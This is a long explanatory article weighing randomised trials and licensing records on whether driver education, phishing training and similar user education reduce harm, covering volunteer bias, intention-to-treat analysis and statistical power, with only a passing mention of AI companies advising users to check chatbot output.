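# Does educating users reduce harm? Evidence from driver education, phishing training and warnings, and what it means for AI safety

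## What user education is meant to do and how its effect is measured

User education is any attempt to reduce harm by changing what users know, can do or intend, through courses, exercises or advice. Schools teach teenagers to drive, employers teach staff to spot phishing (fraudulent emails that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files), and software makers explain what a security warning means. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems tell people to check a chatbot's answers, or to read a request before letting an AI agent act on it. Education leaves the hazard in place and tries to teach the people exposed to it how to handle it. Whether this reduces harm has to be tested, and the answer matters because an institution that relies on a course may not provide other protection.

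People have trusted driver education in this way for decades. American high schools enrolled about 200,000 students in driving courses in 1947 and 1.3 million in 1967. The usual course is 30 hours in a classroom and six behind the wheel, according to the US road safety agency NHTSA. *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum* (Williams, Preusser and Ledingham, 2009), a report for the agency, notes that many states let graduates drive at 16 and make everyone else wait until 18. Those laws are based on the assumption that the course makes a 16-year-old safer.

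### From a lesson to less harm

For a course to prevent an injury, the institution has to offer it, and people have to take part, learn the lesson, remember it, and act on it when they face the hazard. They also must not face the hazard more often than they did before.

*A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) splits the middle of this chain into smaller steps for computer security. A user has to notice a message, keep attending to it, understand it and work out what to do about it. Later, the user has to remember it and recognise a situation where it applies. Someone who has studied sample phishing emails may catch a similar email but miss the same trick in a text message. The user also needs the motivation and ability to act. Security is rarely people's reason for using a computer, and many password rules require them to memorise random-looking strings, which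 many people cannot do even if they understand the reason.

Losses along the chain multiply. Take 1,000 new drivers, of whom 200 would crash in their first year, and offer them all a course that halves the crash risk of anyone who takes it. (That would be a remarkable course.) Suppose 10% engage, and that they start out as risky as everyone else. Of those 100 people, 20 would have crashed and now 10 do. The total falls from 200 to 190, or by 5%. In general:

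population reduction = share who engage × reduction among those who engage

Here the reduction is 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, or 5%. If only half of the people who take the course remember the lesson when they need it, and the others get no benefit, the reduction drops to 2.5%. Public health researchers reason similarly. *Evaluating the public health impact of health promotion interventions* (Glasgow, Vogt and Boles, 1999) proposed judging a programme on its reach, its efficacy, and how widely and faithfully organisations adopt it.

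An engagement rate of 10% is realistic. *Driver2020* (Helman and Weekley, 2024) reports on a British randomised trial that offered young drivers one of five voluntary aids, including a road safety course and hazard-spotting training. Between 3% and 16% of people engaged, depending on the aid. For the course, 5% did, even though completing a single online module counted as engagement. None of the five aids reduced self-reported collisions. Helman and Weekley compare the situation to a medicine that cures everyone who takes it but is taken by only 1% of the population.

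Exposure, the last link, can cancel the gains from all the others. Suppose a course makes teenagers 10% less likely to crash per mile, but also gets them their licences sooner, so that they drive 15% more miles in the year. Crashes then rise by 3.5%, since 0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035. Some defenders of driver education think it unfair to blame the course for this, since society has already agreed to let people drive at that age and any group of drivers will have crashes. Williams and colleagues side with those who would count the extra crashes against the course, because legislators grant the early licence expecting the course to make it safe.

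### Comparing like with like

The simplest way to test a course is to compare people who took it with people who did not. In the early 1960s, Allgaier reviewed 30 studies of driver education and concluded that it was associated with fewer crashes and violations. A few years later, McGuire and Kersh found gross design errors in all 30 studies. According to Williams and colleagues, the most serious error was that many of the studies compared students who had chosen the course with students who had not.

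Volunteer bias is the error that arises when people who choose training were already safer than those who do not. An insurer can sensibly give driving-course graduates a discount, as Allstate began to do in 1952, even if the course taught them nothing. When one team of researchers adjusted for factors such as intelligence and social class in 1966, the gap in collisions between trained and untrained teenagers disappeared. But researchers can adjust only for things somebody has measured, and school records do not show how much a 16-year-old cares about safety.

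Random assignment makes the groups comparable from the start. If a coin toss decides which teenagers are offered driver education, the cautious and the reckless will be split roughly evenly between the two groups, as will people who differ in ways nobody thought of. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline for reporting randomised trials, lists a second advantage. Because the groups were formed by chance, researchers can calculate how often chance alone would produce a given difference between them.

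This protection lasts only while the groups stay intact. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they took up what they were offered. If 1,000 people are offered training and 100 attend, all 1,000 count as part of the trained group. Dropping the 900 absentees would let volunteer bias back in, because the 100 chose to come. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guideline for planning trials, warns of "healthy adherers bias", the medical version of the same problem. Some analyses of a large trial in DeKalb County, Georgia, had a similar problem because they counted crashes only among licensed students, and students decide when to get a licence.

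An intention-to-treat result estimates the effect of offering a course, which is what a school or employer needs to know when deciding whether to offer one. Dividing it by the share who engaged gives an estimate of the effect on a person who takes the course (5% ÷ 0.10 = 50%), provided that the engagers started with average risk and the offer changed nothing for anyone else. In this example, the division also magnifies the random error tenfold. In practice, few trials manage a pure intention-to-treat analysis, because people stop answering. In the part of the British trial that dealt with newly qualified drivers, 12,307 people registered and 6,848 supplied complete surveys. Helman and Weekley analysed everyone who gave data, engaged or not, which is close to intention-to-treat but omits the outcomes of people who gave none.

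### What researchers count

Serious harm is rare, so researchers often measure a surrogate outcome, which stands in for harm. Examples are quiz scores, self-reported speeding, and clicks on simulated phishing emails, which researchers counted in a trial at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Surrogates are common enough that a fairly small study can detect a change in them.

These measures can also change when harm does not. Williams and colleagues describe an Australian trial from 1982 in which about 800 men aged 17 to 19 received one of three kinds of driver training or none. The trained men scored higher on tests of traffic law and safety, but the four groups did not differ in collisions. Self-reports can also be ambiguous. In the British trial, drivers who used an app that gave feedback on their driving described their own style as slightly more careless and risky than the control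 group described theirs. Helman and Weekley could not tell whether the app had made them worse drivers or more aware of how they already drove.

How researchers express a result also affects how large it seems. A fall in the crash rate from 20% to 18% is an absolute reduction of two percentage points and a relative reduction of 10%. A fall from 2% to 1.8% is also a relative reduction of 10%, but an absolute reduction of only 0.2 points. For one person to avoid a crash, 50 people have to go through the programme in the first case and 500 in the second. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends reporting both figures, because clinicians and lay people tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative figure.

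### What a null result can exclude

By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Small trials often miss real effects by this standard, so finding no significant difference does not show that a course does nothing. How strongly a null result counts as evidence against an effect depends largely on the size of the trial.

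Williams and colleagues calculated how many students a new trial of driver education would need. They assumed that 20% of new drivers crash in their first year, and they wanted an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power).

| Relative reduction in crashes | Crash rate with the course | People needed per group | Total for two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 6,200 | 12,400 |
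| 7.5% | 18.5% | 11,000 | 22,000 |
| 5% | 19% | 25,000 | 50,000 |

A standard formula reproduces these figures to within about 3%. With p₁ as the crash rate without the course and p₂ as the rate with it, the number per group is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 reflects the 5% threshold and the 80% power. The difference between the two rates enters as a square in the denominator, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample. Rarer harm also pushes the number up. At a crash rate of 8%, a 10% relative reduction takes about 17,000 people per group. Published estimates vary accordingly: NHTSA cites one from 2011 that puts the requirement for a 10% reduction at 35,000 participants in all.

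Williams and colleagues thought that driver education could probably reduce crashes by 5 to 10% at most, but the DeKalb County trial was designed to detect a reduction of about 15%. The hypothetical course described earlier halves the risk of those who take it, but only one person in ten does, so the crash rate falls from 20% to 19%, a 5% reduction. Detecting that reliably would take 50,000 people.

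The same arithmetic applies to the smaller trials. The Australian trial had about 200 men in each group. At a 20% crash rate, a trial with groups of that size can reliably detect only a halving of crashes, so the two groups' matching collision records are weak evidence against a modest benefit. The British trial had about 2,250 newly qualified drivers in each group, enough to detect a fall of roughly 16%. One of the aids it tested was an agreement in which a new driver and a mentor, such as a parent, set limits on night driving and passengers. Only 148 of the 2,356 people analysed in that group engaged with it. Even if the agreement had prevented every crash those 148 would otherwise have had, the group's crashes would have fallen by only about 6%. The trial is therefore decent evidence that offering such an agreement on a voluntary basis will not greatly reduce crashes among young drivers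 as a whole, but hardly any evidence about how well the agreement works for drivers who use it.

A confidence interval shows such limits by giving the range of effects that are compatible with the data. If two groups of 1,000 both had a crash rate of exactly 20%, the usual 95% interval would run from 3.5 percentage points fewer crashes to 3.5 points more, so a relative reduction of 17% would still be possible. With 25,000 people in each group, the interval would shrink to 0.7 points either way. Equal crash rates in a trial that large would be good evidence that offering the course has little effect on crashes.

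### Where training ranks among safety measures

In workplace safety, a rule of thumb called the hierarchy of controls ranks protective measures in order of preference, with training near the bottom. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), puts elimination first, such as changing a process so that it no longer uses a toxic chemical. Substitution, such as replacing solvent-based ink with plant-based ink, is second, and engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, are third. Training is on the fourth level, administrative controls, together with job rotation and rest breaks. Personal protective equipment is last. The upper levels rank higher because they work "without significant human interaction", as when a fixed guard over a blade protects a worker who didn't pay attention in safety training.

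Cranor recommends a similar order for computer security: take people out of security-critical tasks where possible, make the remaining tasks easy, and teach people how to do them. Early antivirus programs, for example, asked the user what to do about every virus, while later ones quarantined infected files by default. Automation is not always an option, because a person may know better than the software whether an attachment is unusual in context, and full automation can be too restrictive or expensive. NIOSH also acknowledges that elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to fit into an existing process, and recommends training workers to use whatever controls an employer has chosen.

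The hierarchy is a design principle that ranks types of measures by how well they work in general. A good course may well work better than a badly chosen barrier. Finding out whether a particular driving class or phishing exercise prevents harm requires testing it.

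## Randomised trials of driver education

American schools began to offer formal driving courses in the 1930s, and from the early 1940s studies repeatedly reported that graduates crashed less. Volunteer bias alone could have produced this result, but the courses spread anyway. A national conference in 1949 settled on the standard 36-hour format. In 1966 Congress named driver education as a major way to reduce crashes and gave the states matching funds for it.

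By then researchers had begun to criticise the early studies. In 1968 reviewers at New York University concluded that there was "no clear proof" either way on whether driver education improved driving. Congress and both supporters and critics of driver education urged NHTSA to find out, according to Williams and colleagues. The agency responded with a large randomised trial.

### The DeKalb County trial

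The researchers listed more than 1,700 things that drivers do, and safety experts rated how much each one matters. Everything of high or moderate importance went into the Safe Performance Curriculum, a course of more than 70 hours, about twice the usual length. Students learned to control a car, spot trouble early and handle emergencies. They practised on simulators, on a closed track and on public roads, sometimes at night. The project hired instructors from around the country and built four training centres.

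The same instructors also taught a minimal course, which covered only what students needed to pass the licence test. It consisted of about 20 hours of classroom, simulator and driving-range work and one hour on the road. A third group got no formal course. The trial included 16,338 students in DeKalb County, Georgia, all of whom had said they wanted a licence as soon as possible. The researchers grouped the students at each school by sex, grades and social background, then randomly assigned students within each grouping to the three arms, with about 5,450 in each. The project cost more than $4 million.

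*School based driver education leads to early licensing*, Cochrane's summary of a 2001 review by Roberts and Kwan, gives the simplest comparison. (Cochrane is a network of researchers who pool the results of health trials.) During follow-up, 27.5% of students in the education group had at least one crash as a driver, compared with 26.7% of the control group. The relative risk (the first rate divided by the second) was 1.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.09.

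The interval is narrow, which suggests that Roberts and Kwan pooled the two courses. If they did, about 4,450 students crashed. The data are compatible with anything from 2% fewer students crashing to 9% more, so a benefit of even 5% over the whole follow-up is unlikely.

Some analysts concluded that the long course did harm. Lund and colleagues reported in 1986 that students assigned to it were significantly more likely than the controls to crash and to get traffic tickets. Peck (1996) reviewed the trial and its reanalyses for California's Department of Motor Vehicles in *Effectiveness of Novice Driver Education*. He concluded that the training had increased teenage crashes by getting students licensed earlier.

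All the analysts agree that the education group got licences earlier. By the end of the trial, 87% of that group had a licence, compared with 84.3% of the controls. The gap would probably have been wider if the trial had admitted students who were in no hurry to drive. It is less certain that education caused harm, because other analyses of the assigned groups found no difference in crashes, and the Cochrane review's confidence interval includes zero effect.

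After the DeKalb trial, NHTSA took driver education off its list of priority programmes, and federal funding fell. Many high schools dropped their courses, partly because of the trial and partly to save money.

### Crashes per licensed driver

Driver education looks better in the DeKalb trial if crashes are counted per licensed driver instead of per student. At six months, licensed students from both courses had lower crash rates than licensed controls, but not later. A fading effect is plausible, since people forget what they learn and the untrained group catches up through practice.

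*A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2025), the protocol for a new trial, still cites this result. It gives a figure of 13.1% fewer crashes in the first six months after licensing, taken from the reanalysis of DeKalb it describes as the most rigorous, and stresses that crash risk peaks in those months.

The course affected when students got their licences, so the licensed drivers in the different groups were not comparable. Suppose each group has 1,000 students. Of these, 800 are keen drivers who will get a licence with or without the course, and 10% of them will crash within six months. The other 200 will get a licence only if the school makes it easy, and 4% of them would then crash, because they would drive only a little. Without a course, 80 of the 800 licensed drivers crash, or 10%. With a course that teaches nothing useful but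 gets everyone licensed, 88 of 1,000 crash, or 8.8%. The crash rate per licensed driver is 12% lower with the course, even though nobody drives any better and eight more students crash.

The gap in licensing was much smaller in DeKalb than in this example. If the course's only effect were to add some drivers who never crashed, the crash rate per licensed driver would fall by about 3% (1 − 84.3 ÷ 87), which is too little to explain a 13% reduction on its own. The gap may have been wider in the early months, though, when the trained students were getting their licences sooner.

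Differences in how much people drove could explain more of it. Walshe and colleagues write that the trial did not record this, but Williams and colleagues say the original report included students' own accounts, in which licensed controls reported driving more than licensed trainees. The training may also have improved skill somewhat. The per-driver figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

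They also don't show the effect of offering the course. When Lund and colleagues counted everyone assigned to each group, they found no sign that either course reduced crashes, even in the first six months in which students could get a licence. By the end of the follow-up, the advantage per licensed driver had also disappeared. Dividing the Cochrane crash figures by the licensing figures gives 31.6% for the education group and 31.7% for the controls.

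Defenders of training can argue that the law, not the lessons, is to blame for earlier licensing. If a state fixed the age and waiting period for a licence regardless of training, extra driving would no longer cancel out a modest gain in skill. Williams and colleagues therefore recommended testing new courses in such a setting. Walshe and colleagues note that the DeKalb trial predates modern graduated licensing, which gives new drivers privileges in stages. These are good reasons for another trial, but they don't make the DeKalb result evidence that training works.

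The minimal course's results also count against the favourable reading. Its students did as well as those from the long course in every analysis, and better in some. If practice at spotting hazards and handling emergencies prevents crashes, students who had 70 hours of it should have done better than students whose course was aimed at passing the test. Both groups were large and had the same teachers. Both had also taken a course, so the comparison does not depend on students who had to learn some other way.

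The more likely explanation for the early advantage per licensed driver is something the two courses shared, such as an easier route to a licence. But it may be that the first few hours of teaching provide all the benefit there is. Williams and colleagues think nobody has explained the result satisfactorily. Whatever the explanation, the trial gives a school no reason to pay for the other 50 hours.

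### Trials in Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Sweden

In a 1973 British trial, researchers randomly assigned students to pre-driver training, full driver training, simulator training or no formal training. According to a literature summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the trained students later had fewer crashes per person but no fewer per mile, so they must have driven less. Training succeeded by the standard applied to DeKalb, which counts the crashes of everyone assigned, although the students do not seem to have become safer drivers. The trial also shows that a course does not necessarily increase driving.

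In a New Zealand trial, driver education apparently led teenagers to get their licences earlier. Researchers randomly assigned 788 students aged 15 to 18 to a control group or a course with 12 hours of classroom teaching and 16 hours in a car, half of them as an observer. Young men who were offered the course got their licences after 111 days on average, compared with 300 days for the controls, and young women after 105 days, compared with 415. According to Cochrane, 16% of the course group crashed, against 14.5% of the controls. The relative risk was 1.10, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.59, so the result is compatible with either a large benefit or serious harm.

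In the Australian trial of about 800 young men, training raised test scores but not safety. The trial is somewhat more informative than its size suggests because crashes were so common. After getting a licence, 42% of the men in both the trained and untrained groups crashed. The relative risk was 1.01, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.23. Training is therefore unlikely to have cut the risk of crashing by a quarter, but it could have cut it by 10%.

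The Swedish trial compared two ways of learning, so it had no untrained group. All the 17-year-olds learned with their parents, and half also had professional instruction, in which they talked through the risks they saw while driving and faced situations designed to show them the limits of their skill. The group with professional instruction had significantly more collisions in the first year and significantly fewer in the second. The fair comparison is the total over both years, which showed no difference.

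None of these three later trials is large enough to rule out a benefit of 5 or 10%, but they do not support the large effects that the early American studies reported.

### Courses for people who already drive

If earlier licensing were the only reason driver education fails to reduce crashes, courses for licensed drivers should work better, because they cannot lead anyone to get a licence earlier.

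The Cochrane review *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (Ker, Roberts and colleagues, 2008) pooled the evidence from 24 randomised trials with more than 300,000 participants. The drug company AstraZeneca commissioned it to find out whether the driving courses it paid for were effective. Twenty-three of the trials were American and one was Swedish. Twenty tested remedial education for drivers with a record of crashes or offences, and the other four tested advanced training for ordinary drivers.

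| Outcome | Trials | Pooled relative risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic offences | 19 | 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Crashes | 15 | 0.98 | 0.96 to 1.01 |
| Injury crashes | 4 | 1.12 | 0.88 to 1.41 |

Taken at face value, education reduced offences by 4% and crashes by between 0% and 4%. These figures may overstate the benefit. Ker and colleagues judged the trials to be of poor quality and found signs of publication bias, which arises when researchers publish favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones. They concluded that the small fall in offences could be an artefact and that the trials rule out even a modest reduction in crashes. The estimate for injury crashes is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

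The education in this review ranged from an advisory letter or a manual in the post to several sessions with an instructor, so the pooled average of 0.98 could understate the effect of a course that works. But the reviewers also looked at correspondence, group and individual teaching separately, and none was substantially better than the others. Advanced training did not differ significantly from remedial training either, though with only four advanced trials this comparison is weak. Drivers with bad records may also be harder to teach than beginners.

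Still, earlier licensing cannot explain these results. For licensed drivers, at least, the lessons themselves seem to do little.

### Supervised practice and the Driver2020 trial

More recent trials have tested aids used alongside learning to drive, such as help with practice. *Can Adolescent Drivers' Motor Vehicle Crash Risk Be Reduced by Pre-Licensure Intervention?* reports a trial of 458 American teenagers, whom the researchers assigned partly at random and partly by a less strict method. One aid was the TeenDrivingPlan, a website that helped parents plan, log and rate practice drives. The other was an hour-long driving assessment with feedback at the end of the learner period, given by a specialist in a car with dual controls.

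According to a press release on Newswise, the TeenDrivingPlan made driving practice better and more varied but did not reduce crashes after licensing. The paper's abstract reports a non-significant relative difference of 20% from the control condition. With so few teenagers and only police-reported crashes, the researchers would probably have missed a real difference of that size.

Driver2020, the British trial of five voluntary aids, was far larger. The Department for Transport commissioned it after the government promised £2 million for research on helping young drivers without new legal restrictions. The trial had two arms, each with its own control group. One was for learners, who could get a logbook app to encourage practice, online training in spotting hazards, or a road safety course. The other was for newly qualified drivers, who could get the mentoring agreement or the telematics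 app, which gave feedback on their driving.

The researchers recruited 28,521 people aged 17 to 24. Of the newly qualified drivers, 56% supplied complete surveys, compared with 20% of the learners (3,292 of 16,214). Another 115 learners gave their collision records by phone.

| Aid | Offered to | Engagement | Collisions per 1,000 miles | Same, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice logbook | Learners | 3% | 0.045 | 0.045 |
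| Hazard-perception training | Learners | 11% | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Road safety course | Learners | 5% | 0.042 | 0.045 |
| Mentoring agreement | New drivers | 4% | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| Telematics app | New drivers | 16% | 0.041 | 0.039 |

None of the five aids had a detectable effect on collisions in the first year after the test. The analysis adjusted for mileage. This adjustment could have hidden the effect of an aid that changed how much people drove, but mileage was similar across the groups.

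Helman and Weekley's results on surrogate outcomes were mixed. New drivers who used the mentoring agreement were more likely to set limits on night driving (15% against 5% of the controls in months four to six) and did slightly less of their driving in the dark. Learners who took the hazard-perception training needed fewer attempts at the theory test and reported less speeding in the first three months after passing their driving test (11.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, against 14.3 for the controls).

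The logbook users practised for 82 hours on average and the controls for 76, a difference that was not significant. The researchers had hoped the logbook users would reach 100 hours. People who took the road safety course reported slightly more speeding than the controls, but this difference was not significant either.

Helman and Weekley find the mentoring agreement and the hazard-perception training promising. However, they compared only the people who had engaged, rather than everyone offered the measures, with matched members of the control group, which lets volunteer bias back in. A learner who completes an optional safety module probably also revises for the theory test and keeps to the speed limit, and matching can only correct for differences that a survey measures. The collision results do not have this weakness, because they include everyone who supplied data.

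The trials do have other weaknesses, starting with attrition. Losing 44% of one arm and almost 80% of the other would distort the results if people who crashed were more likely to drop out of one group than another. The people who remained were similar across groups in age, sex, deprivation and hours of practice, which is reassuring. But the analysis included 712 people from the road safety course and 948 from its control group, so if the two groups started out equal in size, the course group lost more people.

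Participants also reported their own collisions. People may leave out embarrassing ones, but this should affect all groups about equally unless an aid changes what people remember or admit.

Britain suspended driving tests in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and many learners in the trial never got the chance to pass. As a result, the final learner groups were less than half as large as planned. At a crash rate of 20%, groups of that size can reliably detect only a fall of about a quarter or more. Lockdowns also changed how much people drove, and the road safety course had to move online. All the groups lived through the same lockdowns, so the comparisons remain fair, but the results may not apply exactly to normal years. About two-thirds of the participants were women, which also limits how far the results generalise.

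### The offer and the training

Driver2020 is good evidence that when a government offers young drivers optional help, most of them ignore it. This happened even though the participants had volunteered for a road safety study and the definition of engagement was lenient. For the telematics app, recording one journey was enough. In interviews, learners said they wanted whatever would help them pass the test. Some of those who did not engage had never understood what the aid was for, and many people asked for more reminders.

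For all five aids, as for the mentoring agreement, the trial is weak evidence about the effect on people who use them. Too few participants engaged with the aids for Helman and Weekley even to compare those participants' collisions. Driver2020 also did not test making the hazard-perception training compulsory or tying it to the licence test.

Testing whether the training itself works requires a trial in which nearly everyone assigned to the training takes it. Researchers have run such a trial for hazard-perception training.

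### Hazard-perception training with crash outcomes

Hazard-perception training teaches drivers where to look for dangers that are not yet visible, such as a pedestrian behind a parked lorry. It is attractive because new drivers often crash through poor scanning rather than clumsy handling of the car. NHTSA cites a 2015 review of 19 studies of such training for drivers under 21. Trainees got better at perceiving hazards in every study, but none of the studies measured crashes.

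Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training*, did measure them. Raymond Peck, who had written the critical review of DeKalb, was a co-author. They set up computers in six California licensing offices and approached 16- to 18-year-olds who had just passed their driving test. About 78% took part, 5,251 in all. Each office alternated weekly between giving participants the full program, known as RAPT, and giving them only its opening test. Participants looked at photographs from nine traffic scenes and clicked where they would look if they were driving. The training between the opening and closing tests took eight minutes on average.

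This solved the engagement problem, as only 122 of the 2,658 people assigned to the training failed to finish, and the researchers kept them in the analysis. Trainees spotted an average of 6.8 of the nine hazards on the closing test, up from 2.0 at the start. Some of that gain may come from seeing the same test twice, but the comparison group never took the closing test, so the size of this effect is unknown.

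State records for the following year gave the numbers of crashes per driver:

| Group | Comparison | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Males, 16 | 0.080 | 0.096 |
| Males, 17 | 0.129 | 0.074 |
| Males, 18 | 0.116 | 0.075 |
| All males (model estimate) | 0.106 | 0.081 |
| Females, 16 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| Females, 17 | 0.052 | 0.063 |
| Females, 18 | 0.083 | 0.100 |
| All females (model estimate) | 0.075 | 0.084 |
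| Everyone | 0.089 | 0.082 |

Overall, the trained group had 8% fewer crashes, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors imply an interval from roughly 28% fewer crashes to 12% more. Trained males had 23.7% fewer crashes, which was significant, and trained females had 10.7% more, which was not.

The result for males is the best randomised evidence that training new drivers can prevent crashes. A fall of almost a quarter would be a large benefit from eight minutes at a computer, but the result could be due to chance. Testing males and females separately gives two opportunities for a false positive. The more relevant test is whether the effect differed between the sexes, and that difference was barely significant (p = 0.047 in the researchers' preferred model, and between 0.03 and 0.06 in others).

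Thomas and colleagues planned to compare the sexes but did not expect a difference, and earlier research on hazard perception had not found one. They suggest that young men drive more and faster and so have more to gain, or that computer training suits them better. Neither idea explains why 16-year-old males crashed slightly more after training. The training had no significant effect on the time to a driver's first crash.

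Neither the test scores nor the improvement in them was related to crashes. This is also puzzling, because if people crash less after learning to spot hazards, those who scored higher should have crashed less. The result casts doubt on the 19 studies that relied on measures of hazard perception, although clicking on photographs may be a poor way to measure the skill.

Finally, assignment by alternate weeks is not random, since the staff knew which program was running. This is probably a minor problem, because the two groups were well matched on everything the researchers could check. On balance, the trial justifies running a larger one but does not yet show that RAPT works.

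Epstein and colleagues (2022), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported a stronger result from a trial of attention training for teenagers with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The program, FOCAL+, trains people not to look away from the road for long. *A driver’s training that teaches focused attention reduces collision rates* (Ellwood, 2023) reports that the 152 participants were aged 16 to 19. Both groups attended five 90-minute sessions, and cameras then recorded their driving for a year. NICHD, the US child health institute, puts the rate of crashes and near-crashes at 3.4% in the trained group and 5.6% in the control group. The relative risk was 0.60, with a confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.89 (2 Minute Medicine, 2022).

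These percentages are shares of "g-force events", moments when the car braked or swerved hard enough to set off a sensor, not shares of drivers. This creates a problem similar to the one with licensed drivers, because the training could change the number of such events as well as what happened in them. If trained drivers braked hard more often in harmless situations, their percentage would fall even if the training prevented no crashes.

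The training seemed to change the behaviour it targeted. The relative risk of a long glance during these events was 0.76, a fall of 24%. NICHD's summary gives the fall as 76%, apparently from misreading the relative risk. The result is promising for teenagers with ADHD, who have a particular difficulty that the program targets, but whether the program would help other drivers is unknown.

The review *Are interventions effective at improving driving in older drivers?* includes a randomised trial of mental exercises for older people, done in ten sessions over five weeks. Participants who practised quick visual processing or reasoning had fewer at-fault collisions in state records, but those who trained their memory did not. The exercises involved no driving instruction, so the trial supports the general idea that training can prevent crashes more than it supports any driving course.

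Feedback on teenagers' driving may work better when their parents are involved. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors*, randomised teenagers in Ohio who had recently got a traffic ticket and analysed 240 of them over six months. A device in the car recorded hard braking, sudden acceleration and speeding. Teenagers who received only feedback had 106 of these events per 1,000 miles, about the same as the 101 in the control group. The rate was 78 among teenagers whose parents also saw the reports and learned how to talk about them.

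Both groups with feedback drove a smaller share of their miles above the speed limit. The researchers did not report crashes, so these are surrogate outcomes, though data from a sensor in the car are harder to falsify than questionnaire answers. The extra benefit might come from better conversations, or from teenagers knowing that their parents are watching.

Two trials under way may settle some of this. In one, Walshe and colleagues are randomly assigning about 1,000 learners in Pennsylvania to six hours of professional driving lessons, two hours of online training that includes RAPT, or an online course on vehicle maintenance and seat belts. They expect to finish in December 2027. Their main measure of crash risk is hard braking, recorded by a phone app in the first two months after licensing, because 1,000 drivers would have too few crashes to compare the groups.

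The other trial, which began in July 2024, does measure crash rates. According to the registry copy on Syfrah, it compares hazard-perception or attention training with a control program and aims for 8,000 participants. That is about half as many as in the DeKalb trial, which was designed to detect a difference of about 15%. The researchers are also randomising whole locations instead of individuals, so each participant adds less statistical information, because drivers in one place share the same roads and weather.

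## Licensing records and changes in driving law

State licensing records cover many more drivers than any of the trials, and researchers can match them to police reports instead of asking people about their crashes. They also contain the most favourable evidence for driver education. But the people in these records chose whether and when to train, so volunteer bias is always a risk. Laws that require training tend to change other things at the same time.

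### The Ohio records

In Ohio, anyone who wants a licence before turning 18 must take 24 hours of lessons in a classroom or online and drive for eight hours with a professional instructor. They must also practise for 50 hours with an adult and hold a learner's permit for at least six months. People who wait until 18 can skip all of this.

Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, followed 136,643 people under 25 who first took the state's road test in 2018. They matched police crash reports to those who got a licence.

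| Age | Failed first road test | Crashes per 1,000 drivers, first 2 months | Crashes per 1,000 drivers, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21.6% | 26.0 | 129.7 |
| 17 | 30.9% | 32.5 | 158.3 |
| 18 | 37.5% | 40.6 | 179.9 |
| 19–20 | 44.2% | 31.4 | 156.2 |
| 21–24 | 43.5% | 27.2 | 130.5 |

In earlier studies, the youngest new drivers usually crashed the most. In Ohio, 18-year-olds did, and they were the youngest who could get a licence without training. After the researchers adjusted for neighbourhood income and education, time spent with a permit, and performance on the road test, 16-year-olds still had 19% fewer crashes than 18-year-olds over the year and 27% fewer in the first two months. The gap mostly closed in the second half of the year, as one would expect if the younger drivers started out more skilled and the others caught up with practice.

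Other figures in the table fit this explanation less well. Drivers licensed at 16 and at 17 had to meet the same training requirement, yet those licensed at 17 crashed 22% more often. The crash rate rose only another 14% from 17 to 18, where the requirement ends. After the full adjustment, drivers licensed at 17 crashed 6% less than those licensed at 18. Adjusting for test performance may hide part of the benefit of a good course, but the difference is only 9% after adjusting for neighbourhood alone. Something other than training must explain most of the difference between drivers licensed at 16 and at 18.

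Money is one possible explanation. Getting a licence through the training route costs roughly $400 to $550, and people from poorer neighbourhoods tend to get their licences later. In their first year, new drivers from the poorest tenth of neighbourhoods had 176 crashes per 1,000 drivers, compared with 98 for those from the richest tenth. That gap is wider than the one between 16- and 18-year-olds. The researchers could adjust only for a neighbourhood's average income and education, which are crude measures of a particular family's circumstances.

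Hardly any of the 21- to 24-year-olds had taken the course, but they crashed about as rarely as the trained 16-year-olds. Maturity may make up for missing lessons, or people who wait that long to get a license may drive less, but Walshe and colleagues had no mileage data to check this. They also couldn't compare trained and untrained drivers of the same age, because only 0.8% of applicants aged 18 or over had completed training.

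### A 70% difference in severe crashes

The most striking result comes from a later study of Ohio drivers. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Drivers Education on Traffic Safety*, looked at crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, using records of 133,273 new drivers from 2017 to 2019. Those who had completed the mandated training had about 70% lower odds of being in such a crash in their first year. (For events this rare, odds and probabilities are almost the same.)

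Their counts work out at 1.2 severe crashes per 1,000 for trained drivers who passed the road test first time and 1.7 for trained drivers who initially failed. For untrained drivers the figures were 6.2 and 5.8. But an 18-year-old can get a permit and take the road test on the same day, so many of the untrained drivers may have had little practice. The researchers therefore based the 70% figure on a narrower comparison, between 72,024 trained drivers and 1,825 untrained ones who had got their permits between 17 and 17½ and their licences soon after turning 18. Everyone in both groups had passed the road test first time.

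It was a sensible way to even out the practice, but it left very few untrained drivers. Dong and colleagues write that fewer than 100 of the 133,273 drivers had a severe crash. Their counts for the full dataset add up to 360, so the smaller number probably describes the narrower comparison. Working backwards from their regression suggests that only about eight of the drivers with severe crashes in that comparison were untrained. The 95% interval runs from 36% to 86% lower odds of a severe crash for trained drivers. If four of those eight had avoided their crashes, the estimated reduction would have dropped to a little under 50% and no longer been statistically significant.

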